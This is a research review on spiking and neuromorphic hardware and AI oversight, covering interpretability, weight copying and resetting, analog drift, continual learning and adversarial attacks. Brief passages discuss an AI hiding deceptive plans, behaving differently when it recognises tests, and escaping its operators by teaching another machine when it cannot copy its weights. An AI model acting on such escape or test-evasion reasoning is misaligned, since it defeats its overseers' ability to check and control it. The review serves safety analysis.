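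Jonas and Kording ran the opening moments of three video games, treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike, and analysed the data as neuroscientists analyse brains. First they removed transistors one at a time, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. The transistors perform simple functions such as addition and have no special connection with any game, but a researcher might think from these results that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

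Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which parts of the chip influence one another found some real connections but missed others. A method that reduces the activity to a few patterns picked out the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But none of the methods revealed the cycle that electrical engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

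This result also bears on Rager and Webster's suggestion that knowledge of "criticality" could help people monitor what neuromorphic hardware is capable of. A network is critical when it is balanced between signals that die out and signals that keep growing. Neuroscientists often treat a certain pattern in the frequencies of brain activity as a sign of this state. Jonas and Kording found roughly the same pattern in the processor while it was loading Space Invaders, and they thought it would be very hard to explain in terms of criticality. A monitor that relied on this pattern could therefore raise false alarms.

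The experiment has limits as evidence about AI. It used standard methods without much refinement, and the three games exercised only some of the processor's functions. Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip do the same calculation at every step. Researchers can often do something like that with a neural network, because they choose its inputs. The chip was also conventional, so the failure gives no reason to think spiking systems are especially hard to understand. It does show that the complete recordings a GPU allows are only a start toward understanding a system.

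### Explaining one decision

Rager and Webster also wrote that they knew of no interpretability research on computing with spikes, but some already existed. *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) had described a method called Spike Activation Map, which produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that affected a network's decision at each time step. It highlights neurons whose spikes come close together, because these spikes are likely to make the next neuron fire. The effect of the first spike hasn't faded when the second arrives. Kim and Panda checked the heatmaps by comparing them with those from an existing method for conventional networks.

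Agreement between two methods is weak evidence, because both could be wrong. Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) ran more demanding tests in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*. Their own method, Temporal Spike Attribution, also uses connection strengths and the network's final output. It first gives each neuron a score based on its recent spikes. A spike adds e^(−γΔ) to the score, where Δ is the time since the spike and γ sets how fast its effect fades. In one version, a time step without a spike subtracts the same amount divided by B, the number of neurons in the preceding layer.

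Suppose the effect halves at each step and B is 10. A neuron that fired two steps ago and has been silent since scores 0.25 if only spikes count. If silence counts too, the two silent steps subtract 0.05 and 0.1, so the score is 0.10. The method then combines these scores with the connection strengths, layer by layer, to estimate how much each input contributed.

Nguyen and colleagues first used an artificial task in which two sensors could each be on or off and the network had to identify which of the four combinations was present. They knew the rule for this task, so they knew that silence had to matter. A second task used sensors in people's homes to recognize activities such as sleeping and having breakfast. In both tasks, they inverted the parts of the input that an explanation ranked as most important and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. Lower scores mean that accuracy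 fell faster, so the explanation had found inputs that affected the network's accuracy.

| Task and network | Spike Activation Map | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes and silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, shallowest network | 0.628 | 0.404 | 0.115 |
| Two sensors, deepest network | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.520 |
| Household activities, shallowest network | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
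| Household activities, deepest network | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

Counting the absence of spikes helped in every case. Someone who looks only at the spikes, which an event-driven chip makes easy to record, can therefore miss part of the reason for a decision. The explanations got worse in deeper networks, probably because the method repeatedly multiplies numbers smaller than 1, which makes the estimated contributions shrink and sometimes change sign. The deepest network had only three hidden layers, and Nguyen and colleagues say the method isn't mature enough for use.

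A stricter approach uses logic. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, using connections with only two or three possible strengths. Because each neuron either fires or doesn't, they could describe the network as a set of true-or-false statements. They then looked for a set of pixels that guarantees the network's output, but would no longer do so if any pixel were removed from the set.

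The search starts with all the pixels and tries leaving out each in turn. For example, a neuron might fire if at least two of its three inputs are on. If all three are on, the search drops the first input, because the other two still guarantee a spike. It then has to keep both of the others. If it had started with the third input, it would have ended with a different, equally valid explanation.

Unlike most explanations of neural networks, these come with a proof. Kar and colleagues compared them with those from SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each input matters without using the network's internal structure. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant couldn't have affected the answer because they had no connection to the hidden layer. The logical method never marks such pixels as relevant.

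But it is slow, and its explanations are long. The networks had only 8 to 128 hidden neurons, yet the average search took from about three minutes to an hour, even with the faster of two solvers. The average explanation contained 98 to 437 of the 784 pixels. A list of 437 pixels proves that the network had enough information to answer "five", but it doesn't describe the general pattern that the network recognizes as a five.

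The proofs are possible because the networks are binary, and other researchers have produced similar explanations for binary networks without spikes. Spiking makes the task harder because the logical description needs a separate variable for each neuron at each time step. A hidden layer of 128 neurons needs 512 variables for 4 time steps and 12,800 for 100. Kar and colleagues avoided codes based on spike timing partly for this reason.

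### Sparse spikes and sparse concepts

Researchers who study language models often want to know what concepts a model is using, as well as which inputs affected its answer. Single units are a poor guide because many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a pair of functions trained to copy a model's internal state:

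z = E(h), ĥ = D(z)

Here h is the list of numbers at some point in the model, z is a longer list of "features", and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training makes ĥ match h while keeping most features at zero. If h has 4,096 numbers and z is eight times as long, there are 32,768 possible features, of which perhaps 50 are active for a given word. Each feature may then stand for something a person can recognise, such as a mention of Paris or an error in code. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that researchers frequently use other language models to name the features.

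Spiking networks might seem to provide this kind of sparsity automatically, because few neurons fire at once. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examined an image-recognition network with 11.2 million parameters in which the average neuron fired 0.072 times per image. At that rate, a layer of 8,192 neurons produces about 590 spikes per image, and over 90% of its neurons stay silent. An investigator therefore has much less activity to examine than in a conventional layer where most units are active.

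However, an event-driven chip favours having few active neurons, which is different from the few active concepts that a sparse autoencoder produces. A neuron that fires once in 14 images could be firing for dogs, bridges and the colour orange. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that units remain polysemantic in other designs that save computation by using only part of a network at a time. Its explicit aim is interpretability, and it tries to make neurons specialise by allowing only a fixed number to be active.

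The image-recognition study also found that single spikes carry little information. For each neuron, the researchers identified the group of neurons in the previous layer whose activity was significantly correlated with its own. The group's activity reliably reflected what was in the image only when many of its members fired together, which was rare. A layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 33.5 million pairs and far more groups of three or more, so searching for meaningful combinations could be a huge task. Assigning one group to each neuron keeps the search manageable. The researchers tested ordinary image and gesture networks, but they haven't yet interfered with the groups to test which ones cause a decision.

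Someone who only counts spikes can miss information carried by their timing. In *Beyond Rate Coding*, Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025) took existing spike recordings of spoken digits and removed spikes until each input neuron fired the same number of times in every recording. A program that used only the counts could then do no better than chance (5%) at identifying the digits. A spiking network trained on the timing got 23.3% right, and one that could also learn how long to delay its signals got 47.9%.

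For example, two neurons might each fire once for both "one" and "two", but in the opposite order. The spike counts would be identical for the two words. Yu and colleagues also shifted all of a neuron's spikes by the same random amount, which preserves the intervals between those spikes but changes their timing relative to other neurons. This did more damage than moving each spike separately, so the networks seem to have relied mainly on timing between neurons. An investigator would therefore have to record accurate spike times from many neurons at once.

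Spike timing can still be read. The delays are numbers in the network, and researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on short stretches of activity instead of single moments. But a stretch of 100 time steps from 1,000 neurons has 100,000 entries, while a table of spike counts for the same neurons has 1,000. A spiking network that used only counts would be easier to study, but it would give up one of the main advantages of spikes.

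On the evidence so far, spiking networks that use spike timing are harder to interpret than conventional networks of similar ability. In those that don't, sparse firing may make interpretation a little easier. Part of the difference could come from how little work people have done on spiking networks. *Sparse Transformer* warns that even for language models, researchers usually have no known answer to compare their results with, so they can't be sure the features they find are the ones the model uses.

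### A billion concepts without names

Byrnes expects interpretability to be a serious problem for brain-like AGI on any hardware. He thinks such a system's learned world model would contain millions or billions of unlabelled concepts. He thinks a developer could read the rewards, but the plans and desires that grew out of them would be expressed in those concepts.

Suppose somebody had already separated the concepts, and a person could check what one meant in a minute. Working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, that person would check 120,000 concepts a year. A million concepts would take about 8 years, and a billion would take more than 8,000. Other AI systems could suggest labels much faster, as they do for language models, but people would have to decide how far to trust the labels. The labels could also go out of date if the system kept learning.

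To find out whether a system was planning to deceive its operators, investigators might only need to look for concepts that became active when it told known lies, rather than label everything. That would help if the system represented deception in a form people could recognise and behaved in tests much as it did elsewhere. The search would be easier with a complete recording, so it would be more practical on a GPU than on a nanowire device with a few ports.

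Developers can also monitor many language models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) indicates that this method is becoming less effective. Developers might never be able to use it on a brain-like system, which could plan without putting anything into words. They could train the system to describe its plans, but they would still need a way to check those descriptions against its internal activity.

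## Copying, resetting and learning after deployment

Checking a system's internal activity is useful only if people later rely on the same system they checked. Developers can ensure this on digital hardware because a trained network is a list of numbers, which they can copy exactly. A slightly weak voltage still counts as a 1, so small electrical errors don't build up from one copy to the next. This is true of digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 as well as GPUs.

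If an update makes a model behave badly, its developers can reload the version they saved before the update. An auditor can check whether the model in use is the one that passed the tests by computing a short checksum from each set of weights and comparing the two, since changing a single bit of the weights would almost certainly change the checksum.

Copies also make testing faster. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, testers who run 100,000 conversations have a better than 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. At one conversation a minute, a single machine would take 69 days, but 1,000 copies would take 100 minutes. The copies may round numbers slightly differently, as GPUs do, but they all have the same weights.

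### Mortal computation

If engineers gave up exact copying, the result could be what Hinton calls mortal computation, the idea that Ororbia and Friston build on. Hinton introduced it in a 2022 paper that Kleiner (2024) quotes and discusses in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that the same model can run on any of them. A computer that learns could instead use low-power analog circuits and adapt to the quirks of its own hardware, but its weights would then be useless on any other device.

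For example, an analog device might have two inputs and a task that requires connection strengths of 0.6 and 0.9. Its circuits multiply the first weight by 1.2 and the second by 0.9, although nobody has measured this. By trial and error, the device settles on weights of 0.5 and 1.0, which give the right strengths. If those weights are copied to another device, whose circuits multiply them by 0.8 and 1.1, the strengths become 0.4 and 1.1. The second input should count one and a half times as much as the first, but now it counts almost three times as much.

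Anyone who measured the second device could correct for this by setting the weights to 0.75 and 0.82. Under Kleiner's "epistemic" reading of Hinton's idea, mortal computation is ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, so better measurement would make it less mortal. Under his "ontic" reading, the hardware does something an ordinary program can't, and measurement might not be enough. Engineers already correct many analog chips by measuring them, which fits the epistemic reading. But this would be hard to do for the 160 million junctions of a nanowire network.

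### Teaching a replacement

Even if a mortal machine's weights are useless on other hardware, it can still pass on its knowledge by teaching another machine. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton describes a younger analog computer learning to mimic the outputs of an older one. AI researchers call this distillation and also use it to train small digital models to imitate large ones.

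Suppose the older machine looks at a photograph and gives a probability of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "car", while the younger one gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The Kullback-Leibler divergence used earlier to compare simulations can measure the gap:

D = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.12

The younger machine adjusts its weights to reduce this number, then moves on to the next photograph. It learns more from the probabilities than from the word "cat" alone, because they also show that this cat looks a little like a dog and hardly at all like a car.

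The student learns only what the teacher's answers reveal. If the teacher behaves dangerously in response to a particular phrase, and that phrase never comes up during distillation, the student may or may not behave the same way, so tests of the teacher don't fully establish how the student will behave. Distillation is also a poor backup method, because it has to happen before the teacher breaks down.

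Hinton calls this kind of education slow and painful, and he doesn't expect mortal machines to outcompete digital ones. Thousands of copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then average their weight changes. If one copy computes an increase of 0.02 for a connection and another computes 0.04, both can raise it by 0.03. This works because the connection has the same function in every copy, which would not be true of analog devices that had each adapted to their own quirks. Hinton adds that backpropagation scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware. Ororbia and Friston, by contrast, argue in *Mortal Computation* (2023) that AGI may require mortal computation. Hinton's reasons seem a better guide to what companies will build, because they concern how quickly a system can learn.

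### What a network loses when it moves

In *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Weis, Spilger and colleagues (2020) measured what is lost when a network is moved to an analog chip. They trained two networks in software to recognise handwritten digits, then ran them on BrainScaleS-2 with its spiking turned off. Before calibration, the chip's neurons differed by up to a factor of four in how strongly they responded to the same input. Calibration, which adjusts each circuit's settings to make the circuits respond alike, brought the synaptic strengths to within 7%.

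| Condition | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 98.29% | 97.43% |
| Software, with weights rounded as on the chip | 98.10% | 97.36% |
| Calibrated chip | 92.13% | 92.46% |
| Calibrated chip, after retraining in the loop | 98.01% | 96.30% |

Even on a calibrated chip, the larger network made about four times as many mistakes as it did in software. Retraining with the chip in the loop removed nearly all of the extra mistakes. It could also replace much of the calibration, because the smaller network reached 96.07% accuracy on an uncalibrated chip after one pass through the training images.

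Retraining restores accuracy but produces a different network, with weights suited to one chip. Networks that score 98.01% and 98.10% may make different mistakes, so someone who had tested the software version for dangerous behaviour would have to test again after retraining.

Training on analog hardware does not always tie a network to one device. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a digital unit kept a precise record of every weight and rewrote a memristor only when its accumulated corrections were large enough. The network reached 97.73% accuracy on handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues report that models trained this way can be moved to other chips without retraining, which they attribute to the models becoming robust to hardware variations in general. Training can therefore make a network either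 depend on one device's errors or tolerate errors on any device, and only the dependent network is mortal in Hinton's sense.

Other studies suggest that small errors do little harm. In *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025), noise added while transferring weights made almost no difference to accuracy below a critical level, but reduced it above that level. *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* (2026) simulated mismatch between spiking neurons and found that accuracy held steady up to 10% mismatch. At 20%, replacing each neuron with two restored the original accuracy. In *On-Chip Learning with Memristor-Based Neural Networks* (2024), differences between memristors lowered the best result from 97.5% to 97% and the worst from 87% to 84%. All three studies used fairly simple classification tasks, so they can't show how much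 error a system could tolerate in long chains of planning.

### Drift

An analog network can also change while nobody is using or training it. In phase-change memory, conductance gradually falls after the cell switches into its disordered state. Each reading also includes random fluctuations called read noise, so two readings of the same weight can differ.

*VeRA+* (2026) uses a statistical model of drift in resistive memory, a type of memristor. If g is the conductance an engineer intended, the actual conductance after t seconds is

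g(t) = (g + d)(1 + ε)

Here d is a random drift with a mean of 0.089 log t and a standard deviation of 0.042 log t + 0.4118, both in microsiemens. The term ε represents differences between devices and has a standard deviation of 5%. If log is the natural logarithm, a connection set to 20 microsiemens would average about 21.0 after a day and 21.5 after a year, so most of the year's average drift happens on the first day. A program can correct for the average drift, but the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.9 microsiemens after a day, and removing it requires measuring or rewriting individual devices.

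Better materials can reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues set 4,096 memristors to 16 levels, and the levels were still clearly grouped after 24 hours, with slight shifts at the low end. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes phase-change devices with much less drift than usual. It also notes that leading analog memory systems typically calculate with an effective precision of only 3 to 4 bits.

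Drift can also be useful. In July 2026, a team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University published *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, which describes a chip that uses drift to compute. The chip combines neural networks with equations for how something changes over time. As with the simulated neuron in the first section, the size of each time step matters, so a conventional program repeatedly calculates the error and adjusts the step. According to *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* (刁, 2026), the chip stores the step size as the conductance of a phase-change cell and uses the cell's drift to search for a suitable value.

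One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds. The team reports that the whole system is 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 GPU, a figure based partly on simulation. The title of Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) could mislead, because the chip's task was to reconstruct the folded surface of a brain in three dimensions. According to Chik's *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (2026), Yang told reporters that this could help surgeons and improve early screening for Alzheimer's disease.

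This chip uses its material's physics in almost the opposite way from Hinton's mortal computer. It relies on drift that engineers can predict and control, so a second chip made the same way should be able to do the same job. It also stores the neural network's weights as conductance levels, and unwanted drift in those levels would still be an error.

### Harder to steal and harder to back up

A thief who steals a digital model's weights has the whole model, whereas a mortal machine's weights would be of little use without the device. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes a related use of mismatch, called a physical unclonable function. Random manufacturing differences give each chip its own response to a test signal, and this fingerprint can expose a substitute.

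For the same reason, an AI trying to escape its operators couldn't simply send its weights to another server. It would have to teach another machine, which would take longer and give people more chance to notice. But that machine could be a GPU, and once it had learned enough, anyone could copy the resulting digital model. A thief with access to a mortal machine's answers could use distillation too. Sorrentino and colleagues also cover attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, so the lack of a useful weight file is only partial protection.

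Operators would lose a good deal in return. If a mortal machine caused an accident, investigators would need that same device to reproduce what happened, and it might have drifted by then. If it learned something harmful, operators could not restore an exact earlier version. A company would also have a reason to keep using a suspect machine, because scrapping it would destroy everything it had learned.

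Parallel testing would also work differently, because a thousand mortal machines would all differ slightly. Testing each for 100 minutes would not replace testing one of them for 69 days. Developers could instead test the process that produces the machines, as a drug company tests a medicine on many different patients. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) gives a small example. Researchers found good settings for learning a game on each of three analog spiking chips, then tried every set on every chip. They ran 200 trials of 50,000 learning steps for each of the nine combinations. One chip did slightly better than the others, but the agent learned to play in all nine cases.

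That is good evidence that one chip can replace another as a learner. It is weaker evidence about safety, where a fault in one machine out of a thousand could matter more than average performance. Giving up exact copies looks like a bad trade when a system's makers don't fully understand it. They can protect a weight file in other ways, but they have few substitutes for restoring and retesting the same system.

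### Learning after the tests

A system that keeps learning can become different from the version its developers tested, even if its hardware is fully digital. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*. They knew of only a few earlier examples of continual learning on neuromorphic chips, all on the first-generation Loihi, because most researchers test these methods only in software.

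An ordinary network, trained in advance and then frozen, turned each picture into 1,280 numbers. On Loihi 2, individual neurons each stored one example, called a prototype, in their connections. When a picture arrived, the neuron with the most similar prototype fired first, silenced the others and supplied the answer. If no prototype was similar enough, or if the answer was wrong, an unused neuron stored the picture as a new prototype. A conventional computer checked the answers against the correct labels.

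The system learned 40 kinds of object one after another, from one short video clip of each. The researchers measured forgetting as the average drop from the system's best accuracy on each kind of object to its final accuracy. A kind whose accuracy fell from a best of 90% to a final 77% would score 0.13.

Loihi 2 had an average forgetting score of 0.13, while the original version of the algorithm on conventional hardware scored 0.11. A network on conventional hardware that simply kept training on each new object scored 0.65. The algorithm therefore affected forgetting much more than the chip did. Most of Loihi 2's small disadvantage in accuracy came from a setting the researchers chose to save time and energy, which made it store fewer prototypes.

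A system's behaviour can change even when its forgetting score is low. Suppose a mug matches an old mug prototype with a similarity of 0.80, and the system then stores a new bowl prototype that matches the mug at 0.85. The system will now call the mug a bowl, though none of its old connections has changed. The score also doesn't measure new abilities. A household robot that kept all its old skills and learned to open a locked medicine cabinet would have a forgetting score of zero, but its earlier safety tests would no longer cover everything it could do.

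The same algorithm on a GPU would have the same problem. Language models can adapt to examples in the prompt without changing their weights, and operators can undo this by clearing the prompt. If developers let the weights change during use, on any chip, the earlier tests will have been done on an older version of the model.

Because Loihi 2 is digital, its operators could save and restore what it has learned. The benchmarked network had room for 300 prototypes, or 384,000 weights of one byte each, so a complete copy would take 384 kilobytes. The operators could also repeat their tests quickly. A prediction and any resulting update together take 0.33 milliseconds, so 10,000 test pictures would take about 3 seconds if their features were already available and learning was turned off. Testing a more capable AI after every update would be much harder, because its tests might involve weeks of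 work and it might behave differently if it recognised them.

Developers' incentive to leave on-chip learning switched on depends partly on how much energy it saves. One learning step used 183 times less energy on Loihi 2 than the original algorithm used on a small GPU board, but this comparison leaves out the network that processes the pictures. With a compact version of that network, learning accounted for about 15% of the energy spent on active computation on the GPU, so moving the learning step to Loihi 2 could save no more than that share. The incentive would grow if developers wanted to update more of the network during use.

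### Separating the causes

The experiments let us distinguish the effects of analog circuits, continued learning and spikes. Copied weights caused problems on BrainScaleS-2 even when its spiking was off, and memristors drift whether or not the network uses spikes. Loihi 2 uses spikes, but its weights are numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly.

| System | Can people copy it exactly? | Does it stay as tested? |
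|---|---|---|
| Digital chip, frozen weights, with or without spikes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital chip that keeps learning, with or without spikes | Yes, at any saved moment | No |
| Analog chip, frozen weights, with or without spikes | Only approximately | Until it drifts too far |
| Analog chip that keeps learning, with or without spikes | Only approximately | No |

The system in the last row is the hardest to oversee, because it changes and nobody can restore it exactly. A company that sold 10,000 such devices would soon have 10,000 different systems. If the devices were digital, the company could at least reset them all to one version or average what they had learned.

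Spikes did have one small effect on Loihi 2, which was that two similar prototypes could tie because neurons fire only at whole time steps. If a neuron's potential starts at its similarity score and rises by 0.1 per step towards a threshold of 2, a score of 0.84 reaches the threshold after 11.6 steps and a score of 0.82 after 11.8. Both neurons fire at step 12, although a GPU comparing the two scores would choose the higher one. Hajizada and colleagues think this explains part of the chip's lower accuracy. A GPU could reproduce this rounding error, which makes the system no harder to copy or reset.

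## Whether spiking networks resist adversarial inputs as brains do

An AI can fail on an input its developers never tried, even if it has not changed since they tested it. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to cause such a failure. For example, a network may classify an altered photograph of a cat as a lorry, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. Since people still recognise the cat, one might expect a more brain-like network to recognise it too.

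Researchers usually limit how far each brightness value x_i in an image can move. The altered image x′ must satisfy

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i

and the network must get it wrong. A common choice for ε is 8/255. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a unit multiplies each value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the products. If every value changes by 0.03 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.02. If somebody chooses each direction so that the effects add up, the total shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.92. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

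### Why spikes might help

A spiking neuron does not respond to a change too small to take it across its threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the input rises from 0.80 to 0.83, the neuron stays silent, whereas a conventional unit would pass on the extra 0.03. But if the input rises from 0.98 to 1.01, the neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so the threshold magnifies the change. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats neurons close to their thresholds as the key weakness. An undefended network in the study classified only 5.92% of images correctly under a simple one-step attack. A training method that reduced the number of near-threshold neurons by 40% and also made the neurons noisy improved robustness.

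Leak might help because a leaky neuron gradually loses the effect of past input. If it keeps 95% of its voltage at each time step, an extra 0.03 of voltage shrinks to about 0.01 after 20 steps. This is useful against a brief disturbance, but less obviously so against an altered photograph, because the network receives the alteration again at every step.

Many spiking networks also receive images as random spikes, with brighter pixels firing more often, which researchers call Poisson coding. Over 100 time steps, a brightness of 0.50 produces 50 spikes on average and a brightness of 0.53 produces 53, but chance typically moves the count by 5. The alteration is therefore hard to detect in any single value, but it becomes clear when a unit adds up thousands of values. In the example above, chance variation would shift the total by about 0.03, while the deliberate alteration would still shift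 it by 0.92.

### The early results

Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, compared spiking and conventional networks with the same layout and similar accuracy on ordinary images. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories, and set ε to 8/255. In "white-box" tests, they calculated the alterations with full knowledge of the network under attack. In "black-box" tests, they calculated them on a separate conventional network and showed the same altered images to both kinds of network. The figures below are for an attack that alters the image in seven steps.

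| Network and images | Kind | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, white-box attack | Accuracy, black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 90.0% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | Spiking | 89.3% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 88.0% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Spiking | 86.1% | 4.9% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 67.1% | 8.5% | 15.6% |
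| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | Spiking | 64.4% | 6.3% | 16.5% |

The spiking network did better in five of the six comparisons, but its white-box advantage has little practical value. On VGG5, spiking roughly doubled the accuracy under attack, but the network still misclassified 96% of the altered images. The black-box results look better partly because the alterations were calculated on a conventional network, which resembles a conventional target more closely than a spiking one. When Sharmin and colleagues calculated the alterations on a spiking VGG5, the spiking target classified 17.0% of the images correctly and the conventional target 13.8%.

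Spiking networks converted from conventional ones showed no consistent advantage, so spikes alone were evidently not enough. The converted networks had no leak and ran for 2,500 time steps, long enough for the randomness of Poisson coding to average out. In the other spiking networks, stronger leak raised accuracy under black-box attack by 3 to 6 percentage points, and cutting the time steps from 150 to 50 raised it by about 5 points. Rounding the images to 2 bits instead of 4 raised even a converted network's accuracy under attack from about 21% to 28%, and conventional networks can round their inputs too.

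Later designs feed pixel values straight into the first layer and run for only a few time steps. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) found that ordinary training did not make such networks robust, and proposed adding crafted noise to the images during training.

### Gradient masking

The strongest attacks use the gradient, which describes how the network's error would change if each brightness value went up or down a little. For spiking networks, testers have to use a surrogate gradient, as in training. If the surrogate is poor, the test alters the image in the wrong directions, and the network looks robust only because the test is weak. This is called gradient masking.

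Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how much an attack's success depends on the choice of surrogate gradient. They attacked one spiking network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that it normally classified correctly, with ε set to 0.031 (about 8/255). The attack succeeded on 17.4% of the images with one surrogate gradient and 94.6% with another. A researcher who used only the first would have reported that the network resisted more than four attacks in five. For a network trained with the HIRE method, the success rate ranged from 31.3% to 98.5%, depending on the surrogate.

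Sharmin and colleagues' white-box attacks on spiking networks also relied on surrogate gradients, so the small advantage they found may be partly due to how they tested the networks. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network with the same surrogate used to train it can give "a false sense of security", and uses several surrogates in its attacks instead.

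Local learning rules, which suit neuromorphic chips, cause a similar problem. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that the gradients computed by these rules make a network's weaknesses hard to find, and that testers need a second model to calculate better gradients. A chip that learned in a more brain-like way could therefore pass a standard test without being any safer.

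The comparison with people has the same weakness. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a human brain, so the altered photographs that people identify correctly were usually designed to fool some other system. That is a black-box test, and we don't know how well people would do on images designed to fool their own brains.

### What stronger tests found

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that addresses gradient masking. A narrow surrogate gradient approximates a spike closely but is nearly zero for most neurons, while a wide one gives usable values but is less accurate. The test adjusts the width for each neuron, time step and image, and uses an improved method of searching for adversarial alterations.

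The attack was applied to networks already defended in the standard way, by training on altered images. The table compares it with an established attack that uses the surrogate gradient from training.

| Spiking network | Accuracy, ordinary images | Attack success, established test | Attack success, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky neurons, CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| Parallel spiking neurons, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 78.5% | 98.6% |
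| Leaky neurons, Poisson coding, CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 59.6% | 62.8% |
| Leaky neurons, event-camera version of CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 36.1% | 49.1% |

In the first row, the share of attacks that failed fell from 24.6% to 11.6%, so the established test had made the network look more than twice as robust as the new one did. The network in the second row uses a type of neuron with no fixed threshold or reset. One earlier attack, designed for a different neuron model, had succeeded against it only 44.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have "significantly overestimated" the robustness of current spiking networks. Even the success rates they report may be too low, since in a longer run the rate was still rising slowly after 1,000 rounds of adjustment.

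Poisson coding resisted attacks best on CIFAR-10, which supports part of Sharmin and colleagues' explanation, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 7 points. Because Poisson coding makes the inputs random, testers must average over repeated runs, so Wang and colleagues used only 50 rounds of attack against it, half their usual number.

Their study has no conventional networks for comparison, so it doesn't show whether spiking networks are still slightly better. Other evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues applied a defence designed for conventional networks to spiking ones and found them less robust than published results for conventional networks, though they suggest that the method may need adapting. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) report up to twice the robustness of conventional networks on CIFAR-10 in *Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking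 Neural Networks*. Their networks receive the most important information first and can answer before the effects of an alteration build up. This use of timing is a better reason to expect an advantage than spiking in general. The result would be more convincing if it held up under the kind of test that Wang and colleagues developed.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) also reports surprisingly good resistance in an undefended spiking design called SEW-ResNet, and includes checks for gradient masking. Another spiking design, Spiking-ResNet, lacked this resistance, so spikes alone can't explain it. The study attributes the effect to sparse gradients, which arise partly from components that conventional networks also have. Xu and colleagues fooled an undefended SEW-ResNet on up to 93.0% of CIFAR-10 images when the allowed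 change (ε) was 0.031, but on at most 20.9% when it was a fifth as large. Whether such a network counts as robust therefore depends heavily on how large a change the tester allows.

Some spiking networks may well have a small advantage, particularly those with random input or time-based coding. But none of these studies shows anything like the resistance that people seem to have.

### Whether the advantage needs the chip

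Most of these experiments simulated spiking networks on conventional computers, so any robustness they found is available on a GPU. Running the network on a neuromorphic chip doesn't block the attacks either. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) altered recordings from event-driven cameras and confirmed that the alterations still fooled the network on neuromorphic hardware.

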